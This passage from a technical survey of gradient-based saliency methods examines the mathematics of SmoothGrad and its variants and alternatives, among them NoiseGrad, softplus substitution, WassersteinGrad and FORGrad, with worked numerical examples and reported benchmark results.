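Averaging the absolute values of gradients over noise may not give the gradient of any model, smoothed or not. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁), and averaging absolute values gives (h(x₂), h(x₁)), where h(t) = E|t + ε|. If these were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to x₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x₁. But those derivatives are h′(x₂) and h′(x₁), which differ unless x₁ = x₂.

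### Sampling error

Averaging the gradient over a finite number of noisy copies gives an estimate of the blurred model's gradient. The standard error of each pixel's estimate is the standard deviation of its derivative across noisy copies, divided by √n, where n is the number of copies. For pixel 1 in the worked example, cos(50ε) has a variance of ½, so the derivative has a variance of 25 × ½ = 12.5 and a standard deviation of 3.54. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.5, half the value being estimated. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,250 copies. Pixel 2's derivative is always 3, so its estimate has no error.

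Sampling error can itself make a map look grainy. Suppose an image contains many pixels like pixel 1, each with its own independent ripple. Their correct values are all 1, but in a map made from 50 copies, their values would have a standard deviation of 0.5 around 1, and about 2% would be negative. Displaying absolute values also biases the map. A pixel with the same ripple but no trend should have a value of 0, but its average brightness would be 0.4.

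Increasing n and increasing σ both make a map look smoother. More copies bring the map closer to the gradient of one blurred model, whereas a larger σ changes the blurred model itself. Zhou and colleagues found that the map of a dog from the classifier VGG16 settled at around 50 to 70 copies but still had visible specks at 100. They attribute the specks to the out-of-range pixel values, but their comparison doesn't establish this, since sampling error and real fine structure in the blurred model could also leave specks.

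Individual pixels may still be inaccurate after a map stops changing visibly. Going from 50 copies to 100 reduces the standard error by only 29%, which a viewer could easily miss.

### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Two variants make the same noisy copies but combine their gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives, which measures how much they differ across copies. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced VarGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) as "a variance analog to SmoothGrad". They thanked Jaime Smith for the idea but gave no reason to expect the variance to measure importance. SmoothGrad-Squared came from software, and Hooker, Erhan and colleagues described it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*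 (2018) as an unpublished variant that was the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad.

A short calculation connects all three methods. Let g₁, …, gₙ be one pixel's derivatives at the n noisy copies, and let ḡ be their mean. Their variance is

(1/n) Σ (gₖ − ḡ)² = (1/n) Σ gₖ² − 2ḡ · (1/n) Σ gₖ + ḡ² = (1/n) Σ gₖ² − ḡ²

Moving ḡ² to the other side shows that the mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance:

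SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

The ripple that SmoothGrad removes therefore contributes its full variance to SmoothGrad-Squared. The mean square is 1² + 12.5 = 13.5 for pixel 1 and 3² + 0 = 9 for pixel 2. This reverses the ranking a second time, putting pixel 1 back above pixel 2.

| Method, with σ = 0.1 and many copies | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 6 | 3 | Pixel 1 |
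| SmoothGrad | 1 | 3 | Pixel 2 |
| Average of absolute values | 3.25 | 3 | Pixel 1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 13.5 | 9 | Pixel 1 |
| VarGrad | 12.5 | 0 | Pixel 1 |

The order of squaring and averaging determines how much of the derivatives' variance remains. If one averages n derivatives and then squares the result, the expected value is the square of the blurred model's derivative plus the variance divided by n. Squaring each derivative before averaging keeps the whole variance, however many noisy copies of the input one uses.

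SmoothGrad-Squared is a reasonable measure of how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in a pixel. If one pixel of a randomly chosen noisy copy changes by a tiny amount, the score typically changes by that amount times the square root of the pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared value. In the worked example the roots are 3.67 and 3, so a change of 0.001 typically moves the score by 0.0037 for pixel 1 and by 0.003 for pixel 2. SmoothGrad-Squared is a poor measure of what the score does over the width of the noise, where pixel 2 matters three times as much as pixel 1. Squaring also removes the sign, so the map can't show whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the class score.

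VarGrad is harder to interpret as a measure of importance. It gives pixel 2 a score of zero because the derivative for that pixel never changes, and the score would still be zero if the weight were 300 instead of 3. For any linear model, VarGrad is zero for every pixel.

The squared and variance forms tend to agree on real photographs. Hooker and colleagues point out that the two are identical when the mean gradient is zero, and report that for many images the mean gradient is small compared with the mean square. Most pixels in those images would then behave more like pixel 1, with a large ripple and a small trend. This suggests that derivatives vary greatly within the noise across whole images, which extends Smilkov and colleagues' evidence about a single pixel. It also means that SmoothGrad-Squared mostly displays the variation that Smilkov and colleagues considered meaningless. Yet the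 squared and variance forms did far better than SmoothGrad in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests.

### One name, several calculations

Anyone comparing published SmoothGrad results needs to know which version produced them. Hooker and colleagues examined code from PAIR, a research team at Google, whose *Saliency Library* still has a "magnitude" setting that is on by default. The same setting appears in MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, whose SmoothGrad code adds up the squared gradients, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of copies. This ranks pixels in the same order as SmoothGrad-Squared, but because the division comes after the square root, the values shrink as the number of copies grows, roughly halving when it quadruples. MONAI's documentation describes the result as an "averaged sensitivity map" and refers readers to Smilkov and colleagues' paper.

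Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, lists the three methods as separate options and uses plain SmoothGrad by default. Its *NoiseTunnel* component adds the noise. According to the documentation, the default is only five noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of 1.0 whatever the range of the input. With five copies, the standard error for pixel 1 in the worked example is 1.58, and about one map in ten would rank pixel 1 above pixel 2.

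Researchers also use different settings. Hooker and colleagues averaged over 15 noisy copies of the input and attributed that number to the original paper, although Smilkov and colleagues generally used 50 in that paper. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used 50 copies and 15% noise for both SmoothGrad and VarGrad. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried settings ranging from 20 to 300 copies and from 2% to 30% noise.

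| Source | Noise scale | Copies | Default or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues | 10–20% of range | About 50 | Mean |
| PAIR | 15% of range | 25 | Mean square |
| MONAI | 15% of range | 25 | Root of summed squares, divided by n |
| Captum | 1.0 in input units | 5 | Mean |
| *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* | 15% of range | 50 | Mean and variance |

Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution as one of five choices that define an attribution method. On that view, two SmoothGrad maps made with different noise scales explain different quantities, even if neither squares the gradients.

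### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

A year after SmoothGrad appeared, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded that it "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They reached this conclusion by expanding the gradient in a Taylor series, which predicts a function's value at a nearby point from its derivatives at the starting point. For a single pixel with derivative g, the series for a noisy copy is

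g(x + ε) = g(x) + ε g′(x) + (ε²/2) g″(x) + (ε³/6) g‴(x) + …

Averaging over the noise removes the odd powers of ε, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The average of ε² is σ² and the average of ε⁴ is 3σ⁴, so

SmoothGrad(x) = g(x) + (σ²/2) g″(x) + (σ⁴/8) g⁗(x) + …

Seo and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of pixels and bounded the error from cutting the series short. They reasoned that if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient, the formula would contain a smoothing term. They found only the raw gradient and a series of higher derivatives, and concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient.

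The conclusion doesn't follow, because the higher-derivative terms are what smooth g. The σ² term lowers the peaks of g, where the second derivative is negative, and raises the troughs, where it is positive. For a wave cos(ωx), each successive term multiplies the wave by the next term in the series for e^(−ω²σ²/2). The full sum therefore multiplies the wave by e^(−ω²σ²/2), which is the low-pass filter that Gaussian averaging produces. Seo and colleagues' formula and the convolution identity express the same quantity.

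The worked example shows how the difference in form can mislead. At the origin with σ = 0.1, the series for pixel 1 begins 6 − 62.5 + 390.6 − 1,627.6. Its terms grow to more than 150,000 in magnitude before they start to shrink, but the full sum is 1.00002, so the first few terms don't resemble smoothing. With σ = 0.01, the first three terms, 6 − 0.625 + 0.039, give 5.414, close to the exact value of 5.412. The series is practical only when the noise is narrow compared with the ripple. Seo and colleagues considered the series intractable to compute for a real network, so they had no experiment that could have exposed this problem.

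ReLU networks are a separate problem, because the theorem requires a model with many continuous derivatives. Within a linear region, all derivatives of the gradient are zero, so the series would reduce to the raw gradient, as if SmoothGrad changed nothing. For the two-unit ReLU network in the first section, it would give pixel 2 a value of 2 at the input (0.8, 0.49), where the true average with σ = 0.05 is 0.74. Seo and colleagues reply that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but two functions with similar values can have very different slopes. In the worked example, f never differs from x₁ + 3x₂ by more than 0.1, yet its derivative for pixel 1 at the origin is 6 rather than 1.

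Their conclusion that VarGrad is "independent of the gradient", which Adebayo and colleagues repeated in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, is more accurate. It is true of the gradient at the input itself, because adding the same constant to a pixel's derivative everywhere changes its raw gradient but not its variance, as in the example with a weight of 3 or 300. But VarGrad still depends entirely on how gradients differ across the noisy copies.

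The series that Seo and colleagues give for VarGrad is incomplete. The variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms, but their series omits the covariances between correlated terms such as ε² and ε⁴. For pixel 1 in the worked example, the ε² term alone contributes 7,812.5. None of the other squared terms is negative, so the series can't equal the true variance of 12.5 without the missing covariances. Adding them doesn't change the conclusion about independence, because they also contain only higher derivatives.

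Seo and colleagues conjectured that higher-order derivatives are connected with sensible explanations. The convolution identity explains more simply why these derivatives appear. SmoothGrad averages gradients over the area around an input, and the derivatives of a smooth function at that input describe how the function behaves nearby.

### Other kernels

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, build the convolution identity into a general framework. They start from mollifiers, functions used to smooth other functions by convolution. A mollifier φ has a total area of 1 and can be made arbitrarily narrow. As its width shrinks to zero, the blurred model f ∗ φ approaches the original model f. The framework includes both forms of the identity, since the derivative of f ∗ φ equals both f′ ∗ φ and f ∗ φ′.

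The user may draw the noise from some other distribution q, provided that each gradient then gets a weight to compensate:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x − tₖ) · φ(tₖ) / q(tₖ)

Zhou and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average and converges to the blurred model's gradient as n grows. The mollifier determines what the estimate converges to, and q determines how quickly. If q and φ are the same Gaussian, all the weights equal 1 and the formula reduces to SmoothGrad.

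Their definition requires a mollifier to have compact support, meaning that it is zero outside a bounded region. They state that the Gaussian qualifies, but it is positive everywhere. This error doesn't affect SmoothGrad, because a Gaussian's tails fall off fast enough for the identity to hold without compact support. The condition does matter for another of their kernels, the Poisson kernel 1/(π(1 + x²)), whose tails are so heavy that the average of a single ReLU over them is infinite. The average gradient still exists, because a ReLU's slope is never more than 1, but it may not be the gradient of any finite blurred model.

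Zhou and colleagues compared five kernels on four measures. For input averaging, the choice of kernel mattered less than whether to smooth at all. On localisation, which measures how well a map picks out features that people recognise, the kernels scored 0.675 to 0.704, compared with 0.641 for the raw gradient. On sparseness, which measures how concentrated the scores are, the raw gradient did better, scoring 0.559 compared with 0.508 to 0.520 for the kernels.

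Two of the five kernels, the hyperbolic and the sigmoid, are the same curve at different widths, and the rule used to set the widths makes them identical. Any difference between their results therefore comes from random sampling or other computational noise. On invariance, which tests whether an explanation stays the same when a constant shift is added to the data, the two scored 0.5966 and 0.5921. All five kernels scored between 0.5921 and 0.5972, a range barely wider than the gap between the two identical kernels, so the invariance results give no reason to prefer another kernel to the Gaussian.

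## Averaging over weights, activations and shifted maps

Several methods change more than SmoothGrad's kernel. Some add noise to the network's weights instead of the image, or average over many separately trained networks. Others smooth the units inside the network, so they need no random samples. WassersteinGrad still uses noisy inputs, but it combines their maps in a way that accounts for highlights shifting position from one map to another.

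### Noise on the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2022) observed in *NoiseGrad* that SmoothGrad's usual noise level of 10–20% is high enough to push images across the classifier's decision boundary, which significantly reduces accuracy. They therefore suspected that SmoothGrad does more than even out small fluctuations. Some noisy copies land near the boundary, where the class probability is steepest, and may supply much of the useful signal. This would explain why visible noise helps, unlike Smilkov and colleagues' argument about invisible fluctuations.

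A classifier with a single input x shows the effect. Its class probability is 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), so the boundary is at x = 0. At x = 1, the slope is only 0.00045 because the probability is already almost 1. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to this input gives an average slope of 0.13, about 280 times as large, and most of it comes from the few noisy copies that land close to the boundary. Moving the boundary by the same random amounts while keeping the input fixed would give the same average, because the probability depends only on the distance between the input and the boundary.

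The argument depends on taking the gradient of a probability. The score inside the exponent, 10x, has a slope of 10 everywhere, so crossing the boundary does not increase its gradient. Many saliency maps use scores of this kind, and the hypothesis gives less reason to expect an improvement for them.

NoiseGrad moves the boundary by altering the network. It multiplies every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and computes an explanation from the altered network. It repeats this M times and averages the explanations. For plain gradients, the formula is

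NoiseGrad(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(x; W·ηᵢ), where each ηᵢ is a fresh set of random factors

As M grows, this approaches the gradient of the altered networks' average output. Bykov and colleagues present the random factors as a substitute that takes less computation than Bayesian learning, which draws the weights from a probability distribution fitted to the training data.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, the second unit is just off at (0.8, 0.49). Noise with σ = 0.05, applied to the weights but not the constants, switches this unit on about 34% of the time. The second pixel's derivative then falls from 2 to an average of 0.92, compared with 0.74 for SmoothGrad with the same σ. For a single unit, multiplying a weight by a random factor has the same effect on the unit's input as multiplying the pixel by that factor. The noise in the first layer therefore increases with a pixel's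 brightness and is zero for a pixel with the value 0. Each unit also has its own factors, so no single noisy image could reproduce the effect on a whole layer.

Bykov and colleagues recommend raising σ until the classifier loses about 5% of its accuracy advantage over random guessing. A ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy has an advantage of 80 percentage points, so its accuracy should fall by 4 points, to 86%. Anyone with labelled test data can check this rule on their classifier, whereas SmoothGrad's 10–20% noise level was chosen by looking at maps.

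FusionGrad averages over both noisy images and altered networks, with each noise scale set to half its usual value. Bykov and colleagues found 10 samples sufficient. Ten noisy images for each of ten altered networks require 100 gradients, twice as many as a typical SmoothGrad map uses. Each altered network also takes more computation to produce than a noisy image, because networks usually have more weights than images have pixels.

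Their main test used handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. Every digit class had the same mix of backgrounds, so the classifier could gain little by using anything except the digit. This makes localisation (how much the highest scores fall on or around the digit) better evidence than it would be with ordinary photographs. The results are averages over 256 images.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
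|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

FusionGrad's largest improvement over SmoothGrad is in stability. Its maps changed about a quarter as much under small perturbations. Faithfulness rose by only 0.023, although Bykov and colleagues report the improvement as statistically significant. FusionGrad also located the digits better in all six network architectures tested, by 0.002 to 0.021 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

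These results support NoiseGrad as a practical method more than they support the boundary hypothesis. Maps looked best with σ between 0.2 and 0.4, the range selected by the 5% rule, and became noisy above 0.4, where the altered networks could no longer classify the images. Ordinary smoothing would produce much the same pattern, since maps stay grainy when too little noise is added and the network stops working when there is too much.

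### Smoothing each unit

Random sampling is unnecessary for a single ReLU, because the average has an exact formula. Let z be the unit's input, and let noise add a Gaussian amount η with standard deviation s. The unit's derivative is 1 when z + η is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average derivative is the probability that z + η is positive:

E[ReLU′(z + η)] = P(η > −z) = Φ(z/s)

Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than u, so noise turns the step from 0 to 1 into a smooth, S-shaped curve. When the unit takes a single input x with weight 1 and no constant, z = x and s = σ, so the formula becomes Φ(x/σ). With several pixels, each with noise of scale σ, s equals σ times the length of the unit's weight vector.

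For the second unit of the two-pixel network at (0.8, 0.49), with σ = 0.05, this is Φ(−0.01/0.05) = 0.42, the same 42% as in the first section.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proposed a similar change throughout the network. They wanted to protect explanations against images altered to produce misleading maps. Their method replaces every ReLU with the softplus function when computing the explanation, while the original network still makes the predictions:

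softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), with derivative 1/(1 + e^(−βz))

A smaller β makes softplus smoother. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the derivative of softplus changes at a rate of at most β/4, and that softplus approaches the ReLU as β grows. It also recommends smooth activations for the model itself, which changes the predictions as well as the explanation.

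Dombrowski and colleagues proved that softplus matches SmoothGrad exactly for a network with one ReLU if the noise follows a logistic distribution. This distribution closely resembles a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.74/β. For the second unit above, matching σ = 0.05 requires a β of about 35, which gives a derivative of 0.414, compared with 0.421 with Gaussian noise.

For deeper networks they have no such proof, but they observed that softplus and SmoothGrad maps look similar and that both are much harder to manipulate than raw gradients. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 of each for SmoothGrad. They recommend a β of around 1. This corresponds to noise of about 1.74 at every unit, so its effect depends on the size of the units' inputs.

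If β is too small, the explanation can stop depending on the image. As β approaches zero, each unit's derivative approaches a value that depends on the weights but not on the image. Without max-pooling, every image would then get the same map for a given class. That map might look clean and would be perfectly stable.

### Why smoothing each layer differs from smoothing the network

The function ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same as ReLU(x), since the output of the first ReLU is never negative. At x = 0, Gaussian noise makes the function's derivative 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the correct average is 0.5. Averaging each unit's derivative separately gives 0.5 for both, and multiplying these averages gives 0.25, which is wrong because the units always switch on and off together.

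Softplus gives a different wrong answer. The first unit has a derivative of 1/2 and outputs (log 2)/β. With this input, the second unit has a derivative of 2/3, so the product of the two derivatives is 1/3 for every β.

The same problem occurs in larger networks. Balduzzi and colleagues use a sum over routes through the network, in which each open route contributes the product of its weights. SmoothGrad averages these contributions over noisy images. Multiplying separate averages gives the same result if the units along a route switch on and off independently, but the noise in each image affects all of them at once, so they may not switch independently.

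Earlier layers also distort the noise before it reaches later ones. A ReLU with an input of 0 outputs 0, but noise raises its average output to about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. Later units therefore receive a shifted average and noise that is no longer Gaussian, so Φ(z/s) doesn't hold exactly for them even when s is correct. Using the same β everywhere adds another difference, because input noise affects units with large weights more than units with small weights.

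SmoothDiff, from *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025), makes this kind of approximation to avoid SmoothGrad's sampling. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how each of its outputs responds to each of its inputs, and the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. SmoothDiff replaces the average of this product with separate averages for parts of the network. Convolutions and other linear layers have the same Jacobian for every input, so only the nonlinear functions that shatter the gradient need smoothing.

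Hill and colleagues report that their method is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. A SmoothGrad map from 50 copies takes only about 50 times as much computation as a raw gradient, so the comparison must involve many more copies, presumably to reach a similar precision. They also report excellent performance in several experiments and benchmarks.

Breaking up the average removes SmoothGrad's sampling error but introduces a fixed error that more computation cannot reduce, as when the two ReLUs give 0.25 instead of 0.5. The size of this error depends on how strongly the units in a network switch together, and one can estimate it by comparing the result with a SmoothGrad map from a very large number of copies.

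Another method, Semantic Pullbacks, also softens the on–off decisions with a formula instead of repeated noisy runs. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) presents it as complementary to adding noise and combines it with both SmoothGrad and FusionGrad.

### Averaging over trained networks

All the methods so far explain one trained network or slight alterations of it. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, instead trained the same architecture many times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of training images. They then computed each network's map for the same image and averaged the maps.

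A signal-to-noise ratio measures how much the maps varied between networks. The signal is the overall size of the average map, and the noise is the overall size of the pixels' standard deviations across networks. Thirty ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, had similar validation accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%. But their raw gradients had a ratio of 0.59, which means the noise was 70% larger than the signal. For some images, two networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

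Adding noise to the image removes little of this variation. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients and compared the ratios with those for Integrated Gradients alone.

| Data and network | Integrated Gradients | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.612 | 0.627 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Imagenette, VGG19 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
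| Imagenette, ResNet18 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Imagenette, ResNet101 | 0.577 | 0.470 |

The SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images, so small differences between them mean little, but every ratio is below 1. Only GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's internal feature maps, exceeded 1, mainly when it used the top layer.

Smooth activations don't remove the variation either. The VGG19 networks trained with softplus on Imagenette still had a ratio of 0.585 for their raw gradients. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio rose with width, fell with depth and dropped sharply when Woerl and colleagues added ReLUs or max-pooling. In another comparison, using the same starting weights in every run improved the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830, but visible differences remained, so the order of the training images also matters.

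Averaging over n networks reduces the random part of the map by a factor of √n, but requires training all n networks. Thirty networks improve the ratio by a factor of about 5.5 and fifty by about 7, enough to raise it above 1 for every method in the study.

Whether the variation counts as noise depends on what one wants to explain. Woerl and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a classifier to find out, for example, which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. The classifier is only a tool here, so the effects of its random starting weights are a nuisance. But those effects may be part of the explanation for someone who needs to know why one particular network made a decision.

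For example, suppose two pixels always have the same brightness in the training data. One network computes 2x₁, another computes 2x₂, and they are equally accurate. Their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1). The average correctly suggests that both pixels carry information about the class, but it matches neither network's gradient. Woerl and colleagues similarly suspect that some of the variation comes from networks relying on different features of the same object. They add that averaging does not remove other influences, such as the architecture and training settings.

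NoiseGrad cannot replace this procedure because its altered networks all stay close to one set of trained weights, and so share most of the chance effects of that training run.

### When highlights move

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's scores separately, which works well if noise makes a pixel's score vary around a stable value. If noise instead moves a highlight from place to place, the average spreads it over all those places. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that this movement is the main problem when explaining weather forecasts.

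Max-pooling can produce such movement. Suppose two neighbouring positions in a pooling patch have activations of 0.50 and 0.48 and the others are much lower. The first position gets all of the gradient because it has the largest activation. If each activation receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second becomes larger about 39% of the time, and the gradient then moves to it at full strength. One position in a deep layer can correspond to many pixels in the image, so the highlight may move a long way.

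Essafouri and colleagues suggest that attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of the input, have a similar effect. The attention weights help determine where the gradient goes, and a small change in the input can alter these weights considerably. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as diagnostic rather than formal.

WassersteinGrad replaces the pixel-by-pixel average with a Wasserstein barycenter, which averages positions as well as amounts. It takes the absolute value of each noisy map and rescales the scores to add up to 1, so that a map resembles a pile of sand spread over the grid. The cost of turning one map into another is the amount of sand moved times the square of the distance, using the cheapest possible plan. The barycenter μ is the map with the smallest total cost to all the noisy maps μᵢ:

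μ = argmin Σᵢ W₂²(μ, μᵢ), where W₂² is the cost of the cheapest plan

If three maps each have a single highlight, at positions 10, 12 and 17 along a line, their ordinary average has three highlights, each a third as strong. Their barycenter has one full-strength highlight at position 13, which minimises the sum of the squared distances to the original three. The barycenter is a sensible summary if the maps show one feature that noise has moved. If the model relies on different features at 10, 12 and 17, the barycenter puts a highlight where none of the maps has one.

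Computing an exact barycenter is too slow for large grids, so WassersteinGrad adds a penalty of strength λ that speeds up the calculation but blurs the result. As with the average of absolute values in the previous section, taking absolute values at the start stops positive and negative derivatives from cancelling and leaves the final map without signs. A second version restores the signs by multiplying the barycenter by the raw gradient.

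### The weather test

Essafouri and colleagues tested the method on a model that forecasts the weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid with a spacing of about 2.5 km. They explained the predicted rainfall around Paris using the west–east wind high in the atmosphere. For longer forecasts, the model takes its own output as the next input, and the gradient passes back through every step. Each explanation used 20 noisy samples.

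They first measured how far noise moved the maps. With noise below 40% of the wind's range, the forecast error changed by less than 1%, but the centre of mass of the scores moved 10–15 km on average, or four to six grid points. The highest point of the map moved further, by up to about 32 km for one-hour forecasts and about 115 km at the fifth step, while the forecast error still changed by less than 1.5%.

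These distances show that the maps are unstable, but they don't prove that highlights move sideways. If a map has two peaks of nearly equal height, a slight change in either can shift the highest point from one to the other without either peak moving. Similarly, grain spread over the whole map would pull the centre of mass towards the middle of the grid. Essafouri and colleagues also show that the optimal transport plan moves scores between adjacent areas in a structured pattern. This is better evidence of movement, although such a plan represents every difference between two rescaled maps as movement, even changes in height.

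Max-pooling cannot explain the results, because the forecasting model shrinks its input with strided convolutions, which don't select the largest value. The model also has attention layers, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

Essafouri and colleagues compared WassersteinGrad with SmoothGrad on 100 episodes of heavy rain. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top 1–15% of the grid points with estimates from their surroundings, and counted how often this changed the forecast more than replacing random points did. At the fifth step, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757. The standard errors are about 0.016 and 0.017, so the difference is negligible.

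Essafouri and colleagues report that the pattern of a one-hour WassersteinGrad map is about 21 times less sensitive to small changes in the input than SmoothGrad's. Their separate test of different settings, on 25 episodes, suggests a smaller advantage. At the chosen λ of 0.001, WassersteinGrad's sensitivity was 0.35, about a sixth of SmoothGrad's 2.1 in the main comparison. Raising λ to 0.1 reduced it to 0.06, so at least some of the stability comes from blurring.

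WassersteinGrad's maps are also more spread out than SmoothGrad's, even though it was designed to avoid smearing. Its sparseness was 0.32 in the test of settings, compared with 0.54 for SmoothGrad in the main comparison. The version that multiplies by the raw gradient reached 0.83, but its sensitivity score of 3.63 was worse than SmoothGrad's. WassersteinGrad also took about twice as long, 14.6 seconds per map instead of 7.4.

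### What each method assumes

SmoothGrad explains a single trained network, adds noise only to the image, and averages the resulting maps pixel by pixel. Each alternative changes one or more of these choices.

| Method | Assumption in SmoothGrad that it replaces | Assumption it makes instead |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseGrad | The weights should stay fixed while the image varies | Networks with slightly altered weights reach their decisions for much the same reasons |
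| FusionGrad | Only the image should vary | Image noise and weight noise should contribute about equally |
| Softplus substitution | Noise reaches each unit through the layers before it | Every unit needs the same amount of smoothing, whatever its weights |
| SmoothDiff | Random copies are needed to capture how units switch together | Averages for separate parts of the network can stand in for the average of the whole |
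| Averaging over trained networks | One particular network is the thing to explain | Differences between training runs are irrelevant |
| WassersteinGrad | A given pixel has the same meaning in every noisy map | The noisy maps show one pattern in slightly different places |

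## Filtering saliency maps across neighbouring pixels

Map filtering smooths the saliency map itself, without changing the picture, the weights or the activations. In its simplest form, it computes one gradient and replaces each pixel's score with a weighted average of the scores around it, which takes almost no extra computation. Each filtered score has an exact meaning, but it describes a change to a patch of the picture rather than to a single pixel.

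### What a blurred gradient measures

A blur is linear, so one can write it as a matrix K, where Kᵢⱼ is the weight of pixel j in the new score of pixel i. Blurring the raw gradient of a model f at the image x gives K∇f(x). To see what this measures, take a small change d, blur it, and add the result to the picture. The model's score becomes approximately

f(x + Kd) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(Kd) = f(x) + (Kᵀ∇f(x))·d

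Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. In a Gaussian blur, pixels i and j have the same weight in each other's averages, so Kᵀ = K. K∇f(x) is therefore the exact gradient of the unchanged model with respect to blurred changes of the picture. Its value at a pixel is the rate at which the score rises as a soft spot of light centred there gets brighter. (Some software rescales the weights near the image's edge so that they add up to 1, which breaks the symmetry there.)

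A linear model that adds up every other pixel in a strip has a saliency map that alternates between 1 and 0. Blurring the map with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ makes it ½ everywhere. This value is wrong for each individual pixel, but it is the model's correct response to a spot of light spread over three neighbouring pixels with the same weights, because half of the spot's light always falls on pixels that the model uses.

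SmoothGrad gives ∇(f ∗ p)(x), which measures the effect of single pixels on a blurred version of f. Filtering a gradient map across neighbouring pixels instead measures their combined, weighted effect on f itself.

A blurred map can still jump when the input barely changes. In the two-pixel network from the first section, averaging the two scores gives (2, 2) just before the second unit switches on and (0.5, 0.5) just after.

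Blurring the picture before running the network is different from filtering the saliency map. The gradient of f(Kx), where K is the blur, is K∇f(Kx), so it depends on which units are active for the blurred picture.

The term "filtering" can obscure what a method averages over. For example, *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, has a "low-pass filtering" step that averages over noisy inputs, not across the pixels of a map.

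### Why signs must survive until after the blur

Suppose a model subtracts every second pixel in a strip from the pixel before it, so that the gradient is 1, −1, 1, −1. The same blur gives 0 everywhere, which is correct because a soft spot of light raises and lowers the score by equal amounts. Taking absolute values first gives 1 everywhere, and blurring leaves this unchanged, so the map wrongly indicates that the spot has a strong effect.

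Blurring absolute values gives the fastest possible rise in the score when each pixel under the spot can be brightened or darkened separately. Signs are also lost if software first reduces a pixel's three colour derivatives to the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did.

Keeping the signs has a drawback too, because the blurred map of the subtracting model is blank even though the model is highly sensitive to fine stripes.

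### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues filter the gradient by frequency. Their method, FORGrad (Fourier Reparation of the Gradients), has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the image.
2. Take its Fourier transform, which splits it into waves across the image plane.
3. Remove all waves above a cut-off frequency and transform back.
4. Pass the filtered gradient to an attribution method, such as SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, in place of the original.

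The matrix for this filter is also symmetric, so the identity above applies. The filtered gradient predicts the same response as the full gradient to any change in the image that contains only frequencies below the cut-off, and no response to any change that contains only frequencies above it.

Muzellec and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method. They tried values from 224, which leaves the gradient unfiltered, down to almost 0, and kept the one with the highest average insertion score minus deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet images. The best value varied between methods and even between ResNets of different sizes. In one example using the gradient multiplied by the input, a cut-off of 80 left large patches, 10 clearly outlined the important parts, and 5 made the map too diffuse to read.

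They then tested the chosen cut-offs on a different set of 1,280 images. The results for ResNet50 are below. For instability, lower is better.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion, before → after filtering | Instability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
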